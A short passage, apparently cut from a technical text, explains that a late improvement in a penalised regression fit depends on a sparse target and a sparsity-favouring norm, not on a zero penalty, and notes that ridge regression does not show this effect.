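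With this loss, the exact fit already occurs at a small positive penalty, so the late improvement does not require a penalty of exactly zero. It requires a sparse target and a norm that favours sparse solutions, so ridge regression with a vanishing penalty does not show it. The calculation compares finished solutions at different penalties, so it gives the size of a late improvement but not how long training takes to reach it.
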